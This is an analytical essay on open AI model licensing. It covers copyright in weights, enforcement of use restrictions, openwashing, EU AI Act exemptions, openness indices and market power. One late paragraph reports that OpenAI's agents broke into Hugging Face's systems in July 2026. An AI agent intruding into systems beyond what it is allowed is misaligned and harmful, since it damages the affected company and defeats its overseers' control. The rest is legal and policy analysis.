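The laboratory's strongest claim would be copyright infringement, because it could succeed even if the man never agreed to the license. But Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright probably does not cover model weights.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights, mainly because it requires a human author. The US Copyright Office has refused to register pictures generated from a prompt, saying that the user only gives instructions and the machine determines how they are carried out. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to weights. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. They add that copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and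 that weights are largely functional.

Copyright protects compiled software even though, like model weights, it is a long string of numbers that no human wrote directly. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because a compiler merely translates source code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no such original. Photography is perhaps a better comparison for a lab claiming copyright in its weights. A camera records the image automatically, yet courts have protected photographs since the 1880s because the photographer chooses the pose, light and framing. But those choices are visible in the picture, and it would be hard to point to the numbers in a file of weights that express a developer's choice of data.

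The laboratory could try claiming something other than the weights:

- The code that runs the model is probably copyrightable, but the man can use someone else's code to load the same weights.
- The selection of training data might be original enough to protect, but developers usually gather data by automated scraping, and the weights are not a copy of the collection in any ordinary sense.
- If the model has memorized pictures that the laboratory owns, it could argue that the weights contain copies of them. AI companies would hate this argument, since artists and publishers are using it against them.

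Even a valid copyright might not let the laboratory enforce its use restrictions through copyright law. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the conditions of an open source license can be enforced through copyright, and open source developers have relied on this ever since. However, another appeals court held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Blizzard therefore could not treat players of its online game as infringers just for using bots. A ban on harassment looks more like the ban on bots than a condition on copying, so the laboratory might have only a contract claim.

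### Did the man agree to anything?

Someone who downloads a model from its official page and clicks "I accept" probably has a contract with the developer, because US courts generally enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. But people regularly re-upload models elsewhere, and Henderson and Lemley found copies and interfaces with no terms attached. A user who gets the model that way hasn't agreed to the terms. If the license requires people to pass its terms on with the model, the developer has a claim against whoever removed them, who may be anonymous, but still has no contract with the user.

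Several studies have tried to measure how often license terms go missing. Jewitt and colleagues traced models from Hugging Face into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub. They counted 35.5% of the links between models and projects as violations, mostly because the project had a permissive license. Where the model had a license specific to machine learning, only 0.4% of the links led to a project with the same kind of license.

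These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers compared the model's license with the license on the project's files, but a programmer may put her own code under the MIT license even if it calls on a RAIL model. She needs to pass on the restrictions if she passes on the model, but many programs download it from Hugging Face when run. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's compatibility rules to the same links, the violation rate was 3.2%. They think those rules miss the special terms of AI licenses, which is fair, but the tenfold difference shows how much the result depends on the rules.

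Models derived from other models are better evidence, since a fine-tuned copy usually does contain the original's weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about 2 million models on Hugging Face and found that licenses tend to become less restrictive. When a model derived from Google's Gemma carried a different license from its parent, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's use restrictions. Someone who downloads such a model may not know that Google restricted its use.

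Carelessness explains at least some of this, because people neglect even the easy terms of permissive licenses. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 95.8% of the models labeled with such licenses did not include the license text. They argue that this can leave users without valid permission. That seems too pessimistic, since a developer who labeled her own model "MIT" would struggle to sue someone who relied on the label. But developers who often leave out a page of standard text are unlikely to pass on a dozen prohibitions reliably.

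### Would the contract survive copyright law?

Even a user who clicked "I accept" could argue that federal copyright law preempts a contract claim against them. Contract law belongs to the states, and US federal law overrides state claims that amount to copyright under another name. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect. If Congress left something free for everyone to copy, a company arguably should not be able to restrict copying through online terms.

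American courts disagree about how far this goes. The best precedent for the laboratory is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a company sold a telephone directory on disc under a license that forbade commercial use. The listings had no copyright, but the appeals court in Chicago enforced the license, reasoning that a contract differs from a copyright because it binds only its parties. Uncopyrightable weights released under a license are a very similar case, and many courts follow *ProCD*.

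The appeals court in New York took a different view in 2022. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics it does not own, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms, and the court held that copyright law preempted the claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California, where Meta's license requires disputes to be heard, went further. He rejected an attempt by X, formerly Twitter, to use its terms against a company that scraped public posts, saying the terms created a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress made.

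The ban on harassment is more likely to be enforceable than most terms because it protects people's privacy and safety rather than the laboratory's control over copying. Henderson and Lemley think specific restrictions of this kind could survive. They are much more doubtful about terms that stop people from competing or from training other models, and they class Llama-style naming rules as closely tied to copying. Companies have the most reason to sue over the commercial terms, which are the weakest legally.

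### Can the laboratory find him and make him pay?

A public website is easy to find, although the laboratory might not be able to tell whose model runs it. If the man made the pictures at home, the laboratory would probably never know. McDuff and colleagues, who support use restrictions, say that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". Software can scan a project for a particular model, but it cannot easily detect how people use the model. Contractor and colleagues suggest that licensors could require audits or regular reports, which might work for a few business customers but not for thousands of anonymous downloaders.

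The best-known breach of Llama's terms came to light because the users described it in an academic paper. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on Llama 2. Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorized and contrary to its acceptable use policy, but it had no practical way to stop such use, since a Californian judgment would have little effect on a military institute in Beijing. Days later, Meta announced that it would let US defense agencies and their contractors use Llama, so the ban on military use then applied mainly to the armies least likely to obey it.

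If the man in the example lives in California and the laboratory wins, the court could order him to stop and perhaps to delete his copy, but other people would still have theirs. The Stable Diffusion license reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the licensor can't exercise it when the weights are on somebody else's computer. After the first Llama leaked in 2023, according to Henderson and Lemley, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted copies, then gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices.

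Damages are also a problem, because contract law compensates the licensor for its own losses. The man has badly hurt the women in the pictures, but it is hard to say what the laboratory has lost. The women are not parties to the license and generally could not sue under it.

Other laws suit this case better. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used open models to make such images, relying on California's unfair competition law, so no model developer had to prove that it owned its weights. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should ban harmful uses directly rather than rely on companies to do so through licenses. But the US Constitution prevents the government from banning some things that a license could forbid, such as most hate speech.

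As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, despite many clear breaches. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues still described the clauses as untested in court. The cost of suing is only part of the reason. Many AI companies train their models on data from websites whose terms forbid it, so if one of them won a strong ruling in favor of online terms, others might soon cite that ruling against it.

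### Do licenses work without courts?

Defenders of use restrictions reply that most people comply with licenses without being sued. Contractor and colleagues point out that lawyers at large companies review software terms before staff may use the software. A cautious lawyer will not approve a forbidden use even if some scholars think the license might be unenforceable. Individuals can be cautious too. Henderson and Lemley mention a report that a prominent researcher left Google over its alleged training on ChatGPT's outputs, although it is doubtful that OpenAI's ban on such training is legally enforceable.

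Public embarrassment can also get a company to credit a model quickly. In March 2026 the programming software company Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A user noticed the name Kimi in the model's identifier. K2.5's license, like K2's, requires large commercial products to display the model's name, and Cursor's revenue was far above the threshold. Cursor soon acknowledged the base model and admitted that it should have done so at launch. Moonshot then said that Cursor had used K2.5 through an authorized commercial arrangement with the hosting company Fireworks AI, so there may have been no breach. Moonshot still got public credit without going to court. This is encouraging for licensors, but Cursor was an established company with a reputation to lose, and it was only being asked for an acknowledgment.

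Hosting companies offer another means of control. Few people own the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, so most rent access from a host, which can close an abusive customer's account. Hosts are also few, visible and worth suing, which helps explain why Moonshot aimed K3's commercial terms at them. Hosts provide little control over the use of Stable Diffusion, because it runs on an ordinary gaming computer.

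These informal pressures work mainly on people who have something to lose. A police contractor would probably drop a plan to use BLOOM to predict crime once its lawyers read the license, even where the use is legal, and that is a success for BLOOM's developers. The pressures are less likely to stop the man with the website, because he has already accepted worse legal risks than a breach of contract.

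Use restrictions may make honest researchers too cautious. Llama 3.2's terms forbid circumventing the model's safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers say such terms discourage them from testing whether released models are safe.

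## Openwashing, how it is measured and who gains from the label

Openwashing means presenting a model as open or open source while withholding what the term implies. Critics coined the word by analogy with "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly its products are. They apply it to companies that restrict use, as Meta did with Llama's user limit, and to companies that withhold information, usually about training data. Only the complaint about information applies to Muse Glimmer.

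### What companies gain from the label

*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) describes a typical release. A company publishes a blog post that calls its model open source and compares its test scores with those of rivals, but it publishes no peer-reviewed paper and says little about the data. Journalists then repeat the claim, as Wired and Fortune did in headlines about Llama 3. The company gets some of the goodwill toward open software and open science without the legal risk of revealing what it trained on.

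Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compare openwashing to what happened with fair trade coffee, which began as a grassroots movement and became a marketing tool for Starbucks and Nestlé. They fear that large companies will likewise weaken the standard for open source, and that small labs that do publish their data will then struggle to find funding.

The label's value is hard to separate from that of the free weights that usually come with it, which are valuable under any name. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on OSI's forum, a defender of OSI's approach wrote of the "tremendous market value in being considered Open Source". But when outside developers fix bugs, write software that runs a model faster and publish fine-tuned versions, their work can help the original company, and most of them would probably do it for a model labeled "open-weight" too.

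### The European Union's exemption

The label can also reduce a company's legal duties. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, but exempts open-source releases from some of these duties.

| Duty | Qualifying open-source model | Model with "systemic risk", open or not |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
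| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Exempt | Required |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| A public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters and roughly 6 trillion tokens, that gives about 1.2 × 10^24, a little over a tenth of the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, so a model of that size would normally get no exemption under any license.

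To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission rejects licenses that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, restrict use above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial license for particular uses. It does allow licenses that require credit. Llama 4's user limit therefore disqualifies it, and Kimi K3's terms for hosting companies probably disqualify it too.

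The Commission allows a license to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. OSI accepts no such restrictions. A RAIL license might therefore qualify under the Act, although it isn't obvious that Stable Diffusion's blanket ban on medical advice is proportionate.

The Commission also asks for less information than OSI does. Muse Glimmer fails OSAID, but its license and published weights seem to qualify it for the exemption if it is below the systemic-risk threshold. A developer who publishes every document and dataset but forbids commercial use gets no exemption.

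Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, working from a February 2024 draft of the Act, worried that open models would escape detailed documentation and need only a vague summary of their training data. Under the final Act, developers of closed models have to publish the same summary, and the Commission's template covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites. This is less than OSAID requires, but much more than the one sentence on Glimmer's model card. The exemption mainly saves smaller developers some paperwork, so it is a weaker motive for openwashing than Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expected, especially for companies with the largest models.

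The open-source label came to matter somewhat more in 2026. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August. In June it had published an Open Source Strategy as part of a package on technological sovereignty, as Sachiko Muto of Open Forum Europe describes in OpenUK's report. A strategy can't amend the Act, but the label becomes more valuable if governments favor open source in their spending. The G7's digital ministers also approved a "Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language" on 29 May, according to *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a post on a European open source law forum.

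### Scoring a model's openness

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wanted to replace companies' claims with evidence. They found 40 text generators and 6 image generators that their makers advertised as open. They judged each system on 14 dimensions, using only information from its makers, and linked every judgment to its source. On each dimension, a system gets 1 point if it is open, 0.5 if it is partly open and 0 if it is closed.

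Llama 2 shows how the points add up:

| Dimension | What Meta provided | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Only scripts for running the model | 0 |
| Base training data | A vague reference to public sources | 0 |
| Base weights | Available through a consent form | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning data | Over a million human comparisons, unpublished | 0 |
| Fine-tuned weights | Available on request | 0.5 |
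| License | Meta's own | 0 |
| Code documentation | None | 0 |
| Architecture | Details scattered across websites and a preprint | 0.5 |
| Preprint | One, vague about the data | 0.5 |
| Peer-reviewed paper | None | 0 |
| Model card (a standard summary of the model) | Minimal detail | 0.5 |
| Data sheet (a standard description of the data) | None | 0 |
| Installable software package | None | 0 |
| Programming interface | Available after signing up | 0.5 |
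| **Total** | | **3 out of 14** |

ChatGPT, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse included for comparison, scored 0.5. The highest scorers were Ai2's OLMo 7B Instruct with 12.5 points, BigScience's BloomZ with 12 and LLM360's AmberChat with 10. The models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low. For roughly the bottom third of the text generators, developers released little beyond the weights.

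Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that developers were furthest behind on disclosing data. Most models in the lower half came with only generic descriptions of their data, and developers rarely shared the data or methods they used for fine-tuning. Peer-reviewed papers had almost disappeared. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse admit that they assessed data rather superficially, because even very open developers often described their datasets instead of sharing them. A full point for data therefore doesn't mean that anyone can download it.

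The equal weighting is harder to defend. Meta could have raised Llama 2's score from 3 to 5.5 without disclosing anything more about the data, by releasing the model under Apache 2.0, publishing an installable package and opening its API to everyone. Publishing the entire base training set would have added only one point, the same as publishing a peer-reviewed paper. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say people can choose other weights, and predict that companies will lobby for whichever dimensions are easiest to satisfy.

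### The index in 2026

In *Introducing the European Open Source AI Index*, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) presented the successor to their original leaderboard. The index listed 123 systems on 27 August 2026, including some for images, code, video and audio. The list appears to run from the most open to the least. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, is first, followed by Apertus from Switzerland, then BloomZ and Olmo 3. Cohere's Command A, xAI's Grok 2 and Proton's Lumo are at the bottom.

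Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 are in the bottom third, and Alibaba's Qwen is near the bottom. But a company's size doesn't determine how open its models are, since two of Meta's smaller or more specialized models, MobileLLM and Omnilingual ASR, are in the top 20.

Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, is a good test of the openwashing charge because its license is unobjectionable. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry, from April 2026, records open weights under Apache 2.0. Its compilers found no information about the training data and no training code, preprint, paper or data sheet. The model card mostly explains how to run the model. Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of openwashing and noted that it had recently signed an OSI letter in favor of open data. Mistral is at least candid about what it withholds. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes a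 help page where the company says it does not "communicate on our training datasets", though the same page calls the models "Open-Source".

The European Open Source AI Index is stricter about licenses than the 2024 scoring. In 2024, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accepted either an OSI-approved license or a RAIL, and recommended RAILs for riskier systems. The criterion is now whether OSI-approved licenses cover the whole project, including its data sources and training code. A developer who changed nothing between 2024 and 2026 could therefore have lost a point.

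Other graders agree about which models are most open. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, gave OLMo 89 points on its openness index, the top score when the index launched. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 got 67. NVIDIA earned its points by publishing detailed technical reports, tools for building models and some of its datasets.

### Grades or a pass mark

The Open Source Initiative rejects the idea that open source is a spectrum. It compares AI to Linux and BSD, two operating systems with very different licenses that both qualify as open source. A forum reply to Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suggested adding a column to their table to show whether each system meets the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID).

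Other researchers treat openness as a matter of degree. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) replaces "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI". In *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, François and colleagues present a framework that examines each component separately, and they deliberately give no list of requirements. Co-author Mark Surman explains in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026) that a system can have open weights but closed data, or open code but little documentation of how its developer tested it. The framework also covers what surrounds a model, such as moderation and safeguards, because these affect how dangerous it is in practice.

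According to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026), OSI also contributed to this framework. People can describe a system's openness by degrees and still set a minimum for calling it open source.

A pass-or-fail test hides large differences among the models that fail. In OSI's 2024 trial, neither BLOOM nor Grok met OSAID, but BLOOM needed only new legal terms, while xAI had disclosed very little about Grok. Meta would also get no credit under such a test for disclosing Llama's data unless it changed the license.

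Grades let strength in one area make up for a disqualifying weakness in another. Suppose a university publishes everything about a model but forbids commercial use. The model could score 13 out of 14 under the 2024 method, but a start-up still couldn't build a product on it. The start-up first needs to know whether it may use the model, and it can't learn that from a high score.

Assessors using the two approaches can also disagree about the facts. LLM360's CrystalCoder passed OSI's trial, yet the Crystal family is near the bottom of the European index. The two groups may have looked at different versions, or one may have missed some documents.

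The framework in *Communications of the ACM* avoids arbitrary weights by not calculating a total score, but this makes it less useful to an official who has to decide whether a model is exempt under the AI Act. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that regulators may set a cutoff, and a sensible one would require certain things, such as a free license and real information about the data, rather than rely on a total.

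### Does openness spread power?

Widder, West and Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that a model could get full marks for openness from every evaluator and still leave the AI industry as concentrated as before. They published a later version in *Nature* as *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters* (2024). They agree that openness can offer transparency and let people reuse and extend a model. But people also need computing power, data, labor and software frameworks to develop AI, and a few large companies control most of these.

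Ai2 has published the data and code for Olmo 3, so in principle anyone can train the 32-billion-parameter model again, but the computing is expensive. At 400 trillion useful operations a second, an NVIDIA H100 chip would need about 800,000 hours to perform the 1.2 × 10^24 operations estimated above. At $2 an hour, this comes to around $1.6 million, even if nothing goes wrong. A government or a well-funded university can afford that, but most individuals and small companies can't, and the largest models cost far more.

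Openness also does little for the people who label data and rate a model's answers, often for low pay. Publishing their work makes it more visible but doesn't raise their wages.

The argument about frameworks concerns tools such as PyTorch, which began at Meta, and Google's TensorFlow. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that Meta benefited from PyTorch's popularity because outside work was easier to integrate into its own products. Smith, Patel and colleagues, including Widder, add in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) that whoever controls such a platform can influence which designs and benchmarks become standard. Controlling a framework seems to give a company weaker control than owning the chips, because Meta's competitors can use PyTorch freely and have built rival models with it.

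Many advocates of openness accept much of this. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) agreed that openness alone is no "magic bullet" and called for investment in public digital infrastructure. Apertus is an example of what such investment can achieve. Its developers trained it on a Swiss public supercomputer, and it ranks near the top of the European index.

### Who benefits from open models

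The spread of Chinese open-weight models is the best evidence that openness can weaken the largest American companies. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi models also became widely used. OpenUK puts R1's cost at 20% of that of comparable models. It also says Kimi K3 appears to match the best closed models, which is somewhat generous. American companies had more money and better access to chips, but they could not stop others from giving away strong alternatives.

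This doesn't refute Widder and colleagues. Alibaba is itself one of the world's largest technology companies, and China's national policy has supported open source for years, so openness is only part of the explanation. Power has moved to a somewhat larger group of companies, most of which still depend on scarce chips. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) also expects the leading companies to remain powerful, but argues that competition among them can benefit firms that adopt their models, through lower costs and technical learning. Cursor, for instance, built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 instead of training a large model from scratch.

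Hugging Face urgently needed an open model after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. According to Columbia IGP, closed models from American labs could not help the company scope and contain the intrusion, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. For this purpose, Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself, even without the training data or a license that met OSI's definition. Dozens of technology companies then signed an open letter urging the US government not to rush into restricting open models.

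Revenue is another indication of who benefits. According to Mozilla figures cited by the Open Source Initiative, open models account for 20% of usage by tokens but only 4% of revenue. Closed models account for the other 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, so they earn about six times as much per token. Differences in quality may explain some of this gap, but users of open models are clearly getting a lot of AI cheaply.

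Developers who give models away may struggle to fund new ones, which helps explain why Moonshot and Meta now want agreements with companies that host their largest models. Most people who publish a model also reach very few users, since about 200 of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face account for nearly half of all downloads.

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied what users want from openness. They analyzed 134 discussions from between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Some purists demanded the data and code needed to rebuild a model, while others compared weights to the artwork in a computer game, which open source licenses have never required developers to release. Pragmatists cared more about what they could do with a model, and were happy to have useful weights even if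 the release met no formal definition.

Members valued privacy, the chance to experiment and freedom from a provider's refusals. They also wanted models that stayed the same. This stability is an advantage because a company can withdraw a closed model that people depend on. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse mention researchers who built studies on OpenAI's davinci models and could no longer reproduce their results after OpenAI retired the models.

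r/LocalLLaMA is not a typical group of users. Its members enjoy running models at home, and Lee and colleagues found that the difficult software and the better performance of closed models put people off. Still, the study shows a kind of power that Widder and colleagues give too little weight, since users can keep a model they have downloaded even if they depend on a large developer for a better one.
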